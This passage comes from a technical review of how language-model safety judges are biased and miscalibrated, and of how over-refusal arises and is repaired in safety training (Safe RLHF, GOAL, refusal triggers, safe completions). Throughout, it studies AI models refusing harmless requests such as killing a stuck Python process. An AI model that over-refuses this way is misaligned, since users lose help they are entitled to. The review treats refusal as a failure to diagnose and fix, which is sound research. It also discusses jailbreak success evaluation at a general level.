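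The gap between the two correlations is partly due to how widely the rates are spread. Over-refusal ranges from zero to 50% across the audit's models and test sets, so small differences between judges barely affect the correlation. But 65 of the 88 published rates of harmful compliance are below 1%, close enough together that a few borderline verdicts can change the order of the models.

The audit can't settle which judge is better. One of the researchers examined 50 XSTest cases on which the paper says the judges disagreed, and agreed with Llama in 47 and with Qwen in 41. If the judges had disagreed in every case, those counts could total at most 50, but they total 88. Another table in the paper shows perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest, which would leave no disagreements to examine.

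### Apologies, order and style

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to safety-related prompts. In one test, they paired each response with a copy that opened with an apology and a statement that a chatbot could not respond. This opening left any harmful content unchanged, so the right verdict was a tie. In a second test, they paired responses from two different models and measured how much changing one model's responses moved its win rate.

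The first column of figures gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the copy with the apology, minus the percentage in which it chose the original. The other columns give shifts in win rate, in percentage points. A positive shift for order means the judge favoured the response shown first.

| Judge | Apology, same content | Apology, two models | Order, two models | Longer wording, two models |
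|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | −1 |

Length mattered little when the meaning stayed the same. Adding a fake source usually made a response look less safe to the judges, by up to 8 points. Combining several judges in a panel reduced these effects but did not remove them, and the judges that agreed most with people were not always the least affected. The researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Command R models. They found that Command R Plus did best on most of the tests, but they also reported poor results for Command R.

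These effects could have influenced the Safe RLHF results, because four of the five Beaver-v3 replies published as red-team examples open with "I cannot". If GPT-4's preference for such openings had added 15 points to an 82% win rate, the real rate would be 67%, and the harmlessness gain would be about 126 Elo points instead of 268. That is close to a worst case, and human raters' judgments gave a gain of 238 points, which suggests that most of the gain did not come from wording. A study without human raters would have no such check. Dai and colleagues told GPT-4 to ignore the order of the responses but don't mention showing it each pair in both orders, a stronger safeguard.

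Writing style also affects judges that label one response at a time. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, already labelled by humans, in other styles. A person who labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels agreed with at least 99% of those labels. Rewriting the responses as stories affected the judges most.

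| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original → story | Harmless responses flagged, original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |

With 50 responses, each one accounts for two percentage points, so the smaller changes mean little. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more responses out of the 50. A bullet-point style changed the results much less. Placing harmless text around a harmful response can also hide it from some of these judges.

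### Answers that only look harmful

Judges can also overstate harm. A model may agree to a dangerous request and then give instructions that are too vague or wrong to use. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that earlier automated evaluators greatly overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human raters. It also found that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training tended to make its answers less capable. The StrongREJECT evaluator therefore scores both the model's willingness to answer and how useful its answer is. A judge that counts every willing answer as harmful can inflate a weak starting model's harm rate and make the drop after training look larger.

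This approach still compares well with newer ones. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that StrongREJECT and JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller criteria, were among the strongest methods on two datasets. Precision and F1 fell on the dataset that excluded refusals and focused on ambiguous answers. An evaluator's accuracy on a dataset full of plain refusals therefore poorly predicts how it will handle mixed responses.

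*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models and used a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge to select the responses that seemed harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these and judged only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The paper's counts are right, but it swaps the percentages. The labellers counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would fail, so empty answers can't explain the gap.

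Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced subset of these responses. For some requests, they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. The "coin flip" in the title applies to a set of responses that were hard to judge, though. One judge had already flagged every response, and some attacks made thousands of attempts per request, which gave that judge many chances to raise a false alarm. The judges would do better on ordinary output, where most responses are plainly safe. Nobody labelled the responses that the first judge considered safe, so the study can't show how much harm that judge missed.

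### Correcting a measured harm rate

Developers who know how often a judge errs can correct its count. Let $h$ be the true share of harmful responses, $m$ the share of harmful responses that the judge misses, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it flags. The judge then reports

$$p=h(1-m)+(1-h)f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\frac{p-f}{1-m-f}$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language model judges and derives confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in $m$ and $f$.

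Safe RLHF's human figures give a convenient example. In the test by Eiras and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 missed 4% of harmful responses in their original style and flagged 12% of harmless ones. With those error rates, it would report 56.6% for Alpaca-7B and 14.1% for Beaver-v3. Five in six of its flags on Beaver-v3 would be false alarms, and the final model would look almost six times as harmful as it was. The correction recovers the human figure:

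$$h=\frac{0.141-0.12}{1-0.04-0.12}=0.025$$

False alarms cause most of the error here. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about content moderation: when violations are rare, the relative error from false alarms grows as $f/h$, while missed violations reduce the estimate by a roughly constant proportion.

### When the correction fails

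The 12% false-alarm rate comes from six false alarms among 50 harmless responses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%. That uncertainty alone gives the corrected 2.5% a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 5,500 harmless responses with human labels. People could get the same precision without the judge by labelling about 920 of Beaver-v3's responses.

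Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a general condition for when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels to measure the harm rate directly. If a judge is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless responses, its corrected estimate is more precise only when the true harm rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a harm rate of 2.45%, the judge would have to be right about 98% of the time. None of the seven judges they assessed on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, was accurate enough to meet the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

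The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates, $m$ and $f$, stay the same on the new responses, although the share of harmful responses can change. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report unsafe-response rates of 11.08% on unmodified prompts and 18.65% under attack, and found that model judges tended to label safe responses unsafe. Suppose a small labelled sample gave a miss rate of 15% and a false-alarm rate of 30% for these judges. The formula would turn the two measured rates into −34% and −21%. Judges that flag 30% of safe responses, and more of the harmful ones, should flag at least 30% of any collection, so these error rates could not apply to the whole benchmark. Such a mismatch could arise if the sample consisted mostly of borderline responses.

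A negative harm rate is clearly wrong, but smaller shifts in the judge's error rate produce wrong answers that look plausible. Suppose training changes Beaver-v3's style so that Llama Guard 3 flags 10% of its harmless responses, while the developers still correct for 12%. With a true harm rate of 2.45%, the corrected rate would be 0.1%. If the judge instead flagged 15% of harmless responses, the corrected rate would be 5.9%.

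A comparison before and after training is especially prone to this error, because training changes how responses sound. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the use of a judge's error rates on one model to correct another model's score. The correction divides any mismatch between the two models' error rates by $1-m-f$, so the resulting error grows as the judge gets worse. On biology exam questions, that denominator was 0.09 for one judge on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's, and a comparison using shared error rates confidently picked the wrong model as more accurate. These questions had known answers, and a judge's error rates are unlikely to be more stable when it judges harm.

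No formula can correct the results of a judge that detects almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored transaction agents and caught roughly a fifth of known failure patterns. It argues that a reported rate of 0% from such a judge can't put a limit on the true rate without separate human data.

### An evaluation plan

Model judges are still worth using. Al Hasan and Biswas collected about 14.3 million verdicts, far more than people could have labelled. Developers can run the same judge with the same instructions on every saved version of a policy, and most of the judges Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested gave nearly identical verdicts when rerun. People are less consistent, as the low agreement among Safe RLHF's annotators and in the Jev audit showed. Judges are also good at finding the responses that people should read.

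A team that wants to check a safety gain could proceed as follows.

1. **Use an independent judge.** It should not have supplied the training signal or learned from the same labels. In pairwise comparisons, it should see every pair in both orders.
2. **Add a second reference of a different kind.** If the first judge gives a single verdict on harm, the second could score refusal and usefulness separately, as StrongREJECT does. Agreement between them is weak evidence, since judges can share errors, but disagreement shows which responses need a human reader.
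3. **Sample human labels by verdict, separately for each model.** People label a random sample of the responses that the judge flagged and another of those that it passed, without knowing the verdict or which model wrote them.
4. **Score benign prompts alongside.** Both models answer the same pseudo-harmful and ordinary prompts, and the team reports refusals and helpfulness next to the harm rate.

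The third step avoids having to assume that error rates carry over. If $a$ is the harmful share of the labelled flagged responses and $b$ the harmful share of the labelled passed ones, the estimate is

$$\hat h=p\,a+(1-p)\,b$$

In the Llama Guard example, the judge flags 14.1% of Beaver-v3's responses. If people label 300 flagged responses and 300 passed ones, they should find about 50 harmful responses in the first group and probably none in the second. The estimated share of harmful responses is then 2.3%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points from the flagged group. Even if none of the 300 passed responses is harmful, up to 1% of all passed responses could be, which could add 0.9 points to the estimate. Labelling only flagged responses, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, would leave $b$ unknown.

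The fourth step needs prompts that people have checked and found benign. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark with 8,877 adversarial prompts, has no such set. It reports how many safe responses contain refusal phrases but warns against reading this as an over-refusal rate, because the count includes correct refusals of harmful requests.

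## Tracing a wrongful refusal to its cause and repairing it

A policy trained under a harm-cost constraint can refuse a harmless request for several reasons. The cost model may score good answers as harmful, or the weight on cost may be too high. The policy may also have learned correctly to refuse harmful requests but extended the refusals to harmless ones that resemble them. Developers need to know the cause, because a repair for one cause can increase refusals that have another. For example, if they add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to training while the cost model still marks good answers to them as harmful, the policy will learn to refuse more of them.

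### A diagnostic order

Developers should first confirm that the policy wrote the refusal, since a separate classifier may have blocked the request. They then write or sample a good answer and a refusal for the same prompt and score both with the frozen reward and cost models from the end of training.

1. If the good answer has a cost above zero, the cost model is at fault.
2. If the answer's cost is below zero but the refusal has the higher combined score at the final multiplier, the weight is at fault.
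3. If the answer passes both checks and the policy still refuses, the policy has generalised refusal too widely.

Suppose a programmer asks how to kill a Python process that has stopped responding, and the policy refuses. A good answer explains how to find the process and end it. In this invented example, that answer has a reward of 3 and the refusal has a reward of −1, so refusing lowers the reward by 4. The final multiplier is 1.5.

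| What is at fault | Cost of answer | Cost of refusal | Cost saved by refusing × 1.5 | Higher combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost model | +0.8 | −2.4 | 4.8 | Refusal |
| Weight | −0.5 | −3.5 | 4.5 | Refusal |
| Generalisation | −2.0 | −2.4 | 0.6 | Answer |

In the top row, correcting the answer's cost to −2.0 would make answering the better choice without changing the multiplier. In the middle row, the cost model correctly scores both replies as safe, and any multiplier below about 1.33 would make the answer score higher. In the bottom row, neither change would help, because the answer already scores 3.4 points higher.

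The reward model needs checking too. If it scores the refusal higher than a helpful answer, as Safe RLHF's reward model did for about a fifth of the benign prompts in Lambert and colleagues' tests, lowering the weight on cost may not be enough. The cost model can also make that weight too high, because false alarms on other prompts raise the multiplier that all prompts share.

The final multiplier can also be misleading. A policy may have learned to refuse a prompt when the multiplier was at its peak, then kept refusing after it fell because the policy rarely wrote an answer that training could reward. Developers should repeat the comparison at the highest multiplier of the run. They should also check whether the starting model already refused the prompt, because the KL penalty favors that model's behavior.

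This procedure follows from the training objective, and none of the repair studies below used it. One prompt is weak evidence, so developers would apply the procedure to every benign prompt that the policy refuses and count how many fall under each cause.

### Wrong scores or correct labels

Harm scores can be wrong. In the same tests, Safe RLHF's cost model scored the refusal as less harmful than the answer on most benign prompts, so training a policy against those scores can make refusals more likely.

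The evidence for over-generalisation comes from models trained without a cost model. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. Although no training example showed a refusal of a harmless request, the models rejected more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. Early in the training of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of refusing an ordinary question about what happens when a hurricane forms reached about 10%.

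The two explanations overlap because a cost model also learns from examples and can over-generalise from correct labels. The diagnostic shows whether the error is in the cost model or the policy, but not whether bad labels or over-generalisation caused it.

### Why correct labels can still teach refusal

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, October 2026) offers an explanation based on gradients. An example's gradient describes how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect the loss on that example. Training on one example also changes the model's response to another, by an amount that depends on how similar their gradients are.

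For a harmless prompt $x$, define the preference for refusing as

$$m(\theta)=\log p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x)-\log p_\theta(\text{answer}\mid x)$$

Now suppose the model takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, on harmful prompts paired with correct refusals. If their average gradient is $\bar g$, the preference changes by about

$$\Delta m\approx\eta\,\big(g_{\text{refusal}}-g_{\text{answer}}\big)\cdot\bar g$$

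Here $g_{\text{refusal}}$ and $g_{\text{answer}}$ are the gradients for training the model to refuse and to answer the harmless prompt. The change is positive if training the model to refuse harmful requests resembles training it to refuse the harmless prompt more than training it to answer that prompt.

Chen and colleagues found this when they measured these similarities in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gradients of harmful examples were also very similar to one another and concentrated in a few directions, so their effects add up over many steps. Gradients from ordinary instructions were more scattered. In plots of the model's internal states, harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes were separate at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped more in deeper layers. The model therefore seems to have information that distinguishes them and to lose some of it before it writes a reply, although a two-dimensional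 plot can hide remaining differences.

Llama-2-7B-Chat had already been through safety training and was already refusing many harmless prompts, so these measurements don't show how the problem began. Lu and colleagues measured a similar quantity in base models, which had no such training, and also found high similarity between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed that similarity.

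Chen and colleagues propose a repair called GOAL. When the model trains on a harmless lookalike, GOAL removes the part of the gradient that lies along the ten main directions found in harmful examples. It also adds a loss that pushes apart the model's internal states for harmful prompts and lookalikes. GOAL leaves the gradients of harmful examples unchanged, so training on them can still make the model more likely to refuse lookalikes.

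The training set had 500 examples, including 100 lookalikes with helpful answers, and contained no prompts from OKTest or CoCoNot. GPT-5.1 judged the results. The last column is a safety score on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat, % (Chen and colleagues) | OR-Bench-Hard answered | OKTest answered | CoCoNot answered | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.5 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 96 |
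| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 96 |
| GOAL | 77.0 | 97.0 | 90.2 | 96 |

On this model, ordinary fine-tuning with the lookalikes accounted for nearly four fifths of the gain on OR-Bench-Hard. GOAL mattered more for Gemma-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts that Gemma-7B answered from 62% to 58%, while GOAL raised it to 70%.

The study's main implication for Safe RLHF is that false refusals alone don't prove that the cost model is wrong. But the study didn't include a cost model, so it can't rule one out as the cause. Reinforcement learning could also limit over-generalisation more than supervised fine-tuning does. If the training prompts include a harmless lookalike, and answering it scores higher than refusing, training rewards each answer the policy happens to write. Over-generalisation should therefore last longest on kinds of prompt that are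 missing from the training set or that the policy almost never tries to answer.

### Refusal triggers

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (March 2026), Xue, Qi and colleagues look for the wording that the model wrongly associates with refusal. A harmful request usually contains harmless parts. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video includes the phrase "can you help me" and mentions creating a video. Training pairs all of this wording with a refusal. They use the term "refusal trigger" for the harmless wording that remains once the harmful intent is removed.

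The researchers extracted the triggers with GPT-4o. For each harmful training prompt, GPT-4o listed the harmless events and rewrote the prompt to keep them but remove the harm. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. The researchers then sent the new prompt to GPT-4o, kept it if GPT-4o answered, and repeated the extraction if it didn't.

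To test whether closeness to the harmful prompts matters, they had GPT-4o paraphrase each trigger at three increasing distances. They took a version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed and fine-tuned it on refusals and some ordinary instructions. The fine-tuned model refused 71% of the triggers and 45% of the most distant paraphrases, up from 4% and 2% before fine-tuning.

They also examined hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally for each token. For each harmless question in a general test set, they found the most similar triggers by comparing hidden states at the last token, averaged over layers 15 and above. Questions the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than questions it answered were to theirs. This is a correlation, and they measured it in a model trained only on refusals, which would refuse unusually often.

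Their repair uses the triggers as harmless training prompts, paired with answers. The table compares 248 such examples with about 22,000 generic instructions from Alpaca. One pair of columns shows results for supervised fine-tuning, and the other for reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. Both methods use the Llama 3 version described above.

| % (Xue and colleagues) | Before | Fine-tuning, generic | Fine-tuning, matched | RL, generic | RL, matched |
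|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala questions refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Benign JailbreakBench prompts refused | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 | 67.0 | 18.0 |
| School maths problems refused | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 | 98.5 | 57.1 |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench prompts answered | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 25.3 |

Matched data greatly reduced refusals, but the model also answered harmful requests more often. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the starting model's rate, but in their tables this happens in only two of 20 comparisons.

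The generic condition may make the repair look better than it is, because few developers would accept a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems. Lu and colleagues used a similar mixture of Alpaca instructions and refusals, and their Llama 3 model still answered 59% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, so the refusals may have had an unusually large weight in Xue and colleagues' training.

A comparison within the trigger data is more convincing. When Xue and colleagues trained on distant paraphrases instead of the original triggers, refusals on the Koala questions rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, about as high as with generic data. Harmful answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 8% to about 4%. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a vague reply would count as an answer in all of these results.

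The reinforcement learning runs, which used PPO and a KL penalty, are the closest these studies come to Safe RLHF. They show that severe over-refusal can develop without a learned cost model or a multiplier.

### Separating lookalikes before safety training

Contrastive refinement, a method from Lu and colleagues, adds a stage before ordinary safety fine-tuning. It trains the model on 250 harmless lookalikes from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts, so that its internal states become similar for prompts of the same kind and different for prompts of different kinds. The loss applies at a middle layer, and the later layers stay frozen. If the internal states for harmful and harmless prompts have become less similar, learning to refuse the harmful ones should have less effect on how the model responds to the harmless ones.

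Llama 3 went from answering 59% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts to answering 85%, while its share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 93% to 91%. Qwen2.5-7B went from answering 34% to 71%, and its share of safe responses fell from 95% to 94%. When the same XSTest prompts were added to ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered only 59% and 53% respectively, so the contrastive stage contributed something beyond the extra data. The method's high XSTest scores are weak evidence of improvement because its training set included those prompts.

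The main drawback is lower quality. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini, the repaired Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-7B models each won about 46% of the time against the version without the extra stage. Llama 3 also lost 5 or 6 points on two question-answering tests. Chen and colleagues trained models with the same method to compare it with GOAL, and they also found losses in general ability. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, fell from 76% to 72% on a test of physical common sense.

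### Removing the refusal statement

In *Refuse without Refusal*, published in September, Kim and Kim (2026) changed the refusals in the training data. A typical safety example opens with a stock statement such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts, changing only the form of the safety responses. Their judge was stricter than a phrase search because it did not count partial refusals or overly cautious replies as answers.

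| Llama-3.1-8B, % answered (Kim and Kim) | Benign: XSTest | Benign: OKTest | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement and reason | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 44 | 46 | 2 | 4 |
| Refusal statement only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| One of 15 refusal statements, and reason | 55 | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| Reason only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Reason that names the request | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

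The thank-you phrase contains no refusal, yet it did almost as much damage as the refusal statement. This suggests that the repetition matters more than the words. A fixed opening fits every harmful prompt, so the model can learn to produce it from a few alarming words, whereas a reason that names counterfeiting or burglary depends on the rest of the request. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, also link false refusals to repetition. They found that safety data had less than a quarter of the word-pair variety of general instruction data.

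Kim and Kim also tried adding the refusal statement only to responses to prompts that contained one chosen word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". Each time, the model answered a smaller share of the benign prompts containing that word. For "money", the share fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the chosen word was any of the other four, so only about 6 points of the drop are specific to "money". Across the five words, this word-specific drop ranges from 6 to about 17 points, or three to eight prompts out of 50.

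The drawback of training on reasons alone is that harmful answers to direct requests rise by up to 8 points across the Llama and Mistral versions. On four sets of jailbreak prompts, these models did as well as those trained on both refusal statements and reasons.

Safe RLHF's policy generates its own responses during training, so developers can't edit the refusals at that stage. They could change the data for the earlier fine-tuning, but nobody has shown that any benefit would last through training against a cost model that favors stock refusals.

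### Teaching longer answers to ambiguous requests

FalseReject supplies responses to about 15,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Each response distinguishes safe and unsafe readings of the request, answers the safe one in detail, explains any concerns about the unsafe one, and closes with a summary and a caution. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 FalseReject examples.

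With the extra data, Llama 3's useful safety rate rose from 45% to 65% on OR-Bench-Hard and from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's own test prompts. Results on harmful prompts stayed the same or improved slightly. But the useful safety rate also counts partial answers as successes, and the extra data train the model to give answers in that format. The fine-tuning results don't include a rate for full compliance. A model trained this way might answer the Python question and add a paragraph about the misuse of process controls.

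Another group of methods has the model reason about the request before it replies. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports that this reduces false refusals by making models rely less on sensitive words. The result depends on the reasoning the model learns to imitate. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning about five written safety policies. The model's rate of safe responses to jailbreaks rose from 73% to 95%, but its accuracy on benign XSTest prompts fell from 99.2% to 93.6%, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell by 15 points.

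### From judging requests to judging outputs

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), an earlier OpenAI paper, replaces a single harm score with written rules. Each prompt has a target response type: a hard refusal, a softer refusal or compliance. A language model checks yes-or-no statements about each response, such as whether it is judgmental about the user's request. Rules for the target type then rank responses as ideal, less good or unacceptable. Developers can fix a bad rule by rewriting it, which is easier than finding an error inside a cost model. But if a harmless prompt has refusal as its target type, the rules will reward the model for refusing it.

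Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, evaluates the output instead of the request. To illustrate why this matters, Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an older model trained to refuse, for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It gave full details when the request read like an engineering exercise but refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious.

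The new method starts with supervised examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response with

$$r=h\cdot s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness can be direct, by doing what the user asked, or indirect, by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something safe.

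Multiplying the reward by a safety score, instead of subtracting a weighted cost as Safe RLHF does, removes two sources of false refusals. A fully compliant answer already has the maximum safety score of 1, so a refusal can't score higher by being even safer. Prompts also don't share a multiplier, so a false alarm on one doesn't raise the penalty on another.

False alarms can still do damage when the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety. Suppose a good answer has a helpfulness of 0.9, and the safety scorer wrongly gives it 0.5, for a reward of 0.45. It still beats a bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1, but loses to a polite, fully safe refusal that offers useful suggestions and has a helpfulness of 0.6. The policy would then learn to redirect users it should have answered. Multiplying the scores also sets no limit on harm, so a response with a safety score of 0.7 and a helpfulness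 of 1 beats a fully safe one with a helpfulness of 0.6.

### Safe completions against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained with safe completion was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe as the other version on benign and malicious ones. Its safe responses scored slightly higher for helpfulness on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than one point higher on a four-point scale on malicious prompts.

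People who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared responses to prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 beat o3 by similar margins, but those two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

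The new models' failures tended to be milder. On prompts about biological risks, 15% of GPT-5's unsafe responses posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 43% of o3's.

These results are better evidence about refusals in general than about false refusals. The largest gain in helpfulness came on malicious prompts, where the model replaced a flat refusal with safety advice or alternatives. The gain on benign prompts was small, and Yuan and colleagues don't report results on XSTest or OR-Bench. OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour to allow general information that it had previously refused, which may account for some of the improvement. Yuan and colleagues describe Safe RLHF as another way to balance the same two goals but didn't compare their method with it.

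OpenAI's later models still need broad safeguards, even though their outputs are safer. OpenAI reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. These safeguards also obstruct legitimate users, so ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex let people retry a prompt on a less capable model. Retraining the policy would not fix a refusal caused by these safeguards.

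Output graders can also raise false alarms. OpenAI traced one safety test result for GPT-5.5 to requests to translate text with disallowed content. Its policies permit these translations, but the grader flagged them. A grader that did the same during training would teach the model to refuse them.

### Matching the repair to the cause

Of the repairs in the table, only those to the cost model, the weight and the refusal limit have been tested in constrained training, and those tests did not measure false refusals on lookalike prompts.

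| Cause | Sign | Repair | New error it can introduce | Tested under a constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost model marks good answers as harmful | Answer's cost is above zero | Retrain the cost model on absolute labels that include harmless lookalikes | Misses, if it learns to pass alarming content too easily | Yes, by Pandit and colleagues |
| Weight on cost is too high | Answer's cost is below zero, but the refusal has the higher combined score | Lower the weight or loosen the threshold | More harmful answers, on any prompt | Yes, by Dai and colleagues |
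| Weight on cost is too high | As above | Limit refusals of benign prompts directly | Vague replies, and answers to harmful prompts that someone labelled benign | Yes, by Hounie and colleagues, but without a learned cost |
| Reward model undervalues answers | Refusal has the higher reward | Add a helpfulness score, as in Jev-as-a-Reward | Stronger rewards for harmful answers that the harm scorer misses | No, only reinforcement learning without a constraint |
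| Policy generalises refusal too widely | Answer passes both checks, but the policy refuses | Trigger-matched benign data | More answers to harmful requests | No, only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward |
| Policy generalises refusal too widely | As above | Contrastive refinement | Weaker answers and some loss of knowledge | No, only supervised fine-tuning |
| Policy generalises refusal too widely | As above | GOAL | Little measured so far, but harmful examples still pull toward refusal | No, only supervised fine-tuning |
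| Policy generalises refusal too widely | As above, with stock openings | Reasons without refusal statements | More harmful answers to direct requests, and lectures that a phrase search misses | No, only supervised fine-tuning |
| Policy generalises refusal too widely | As above, mostly on ambiguous requests | FalseReject data | Partial answers and needless cautions | No, only supervised fine-tuning |
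| Training judges the request, not the output | Rewording a request changes the decision, although the information is the same | Safe completions | Redirection in place of a full answer, and mild violations that are very helpful | No, only reinforcement learning with a product reward |
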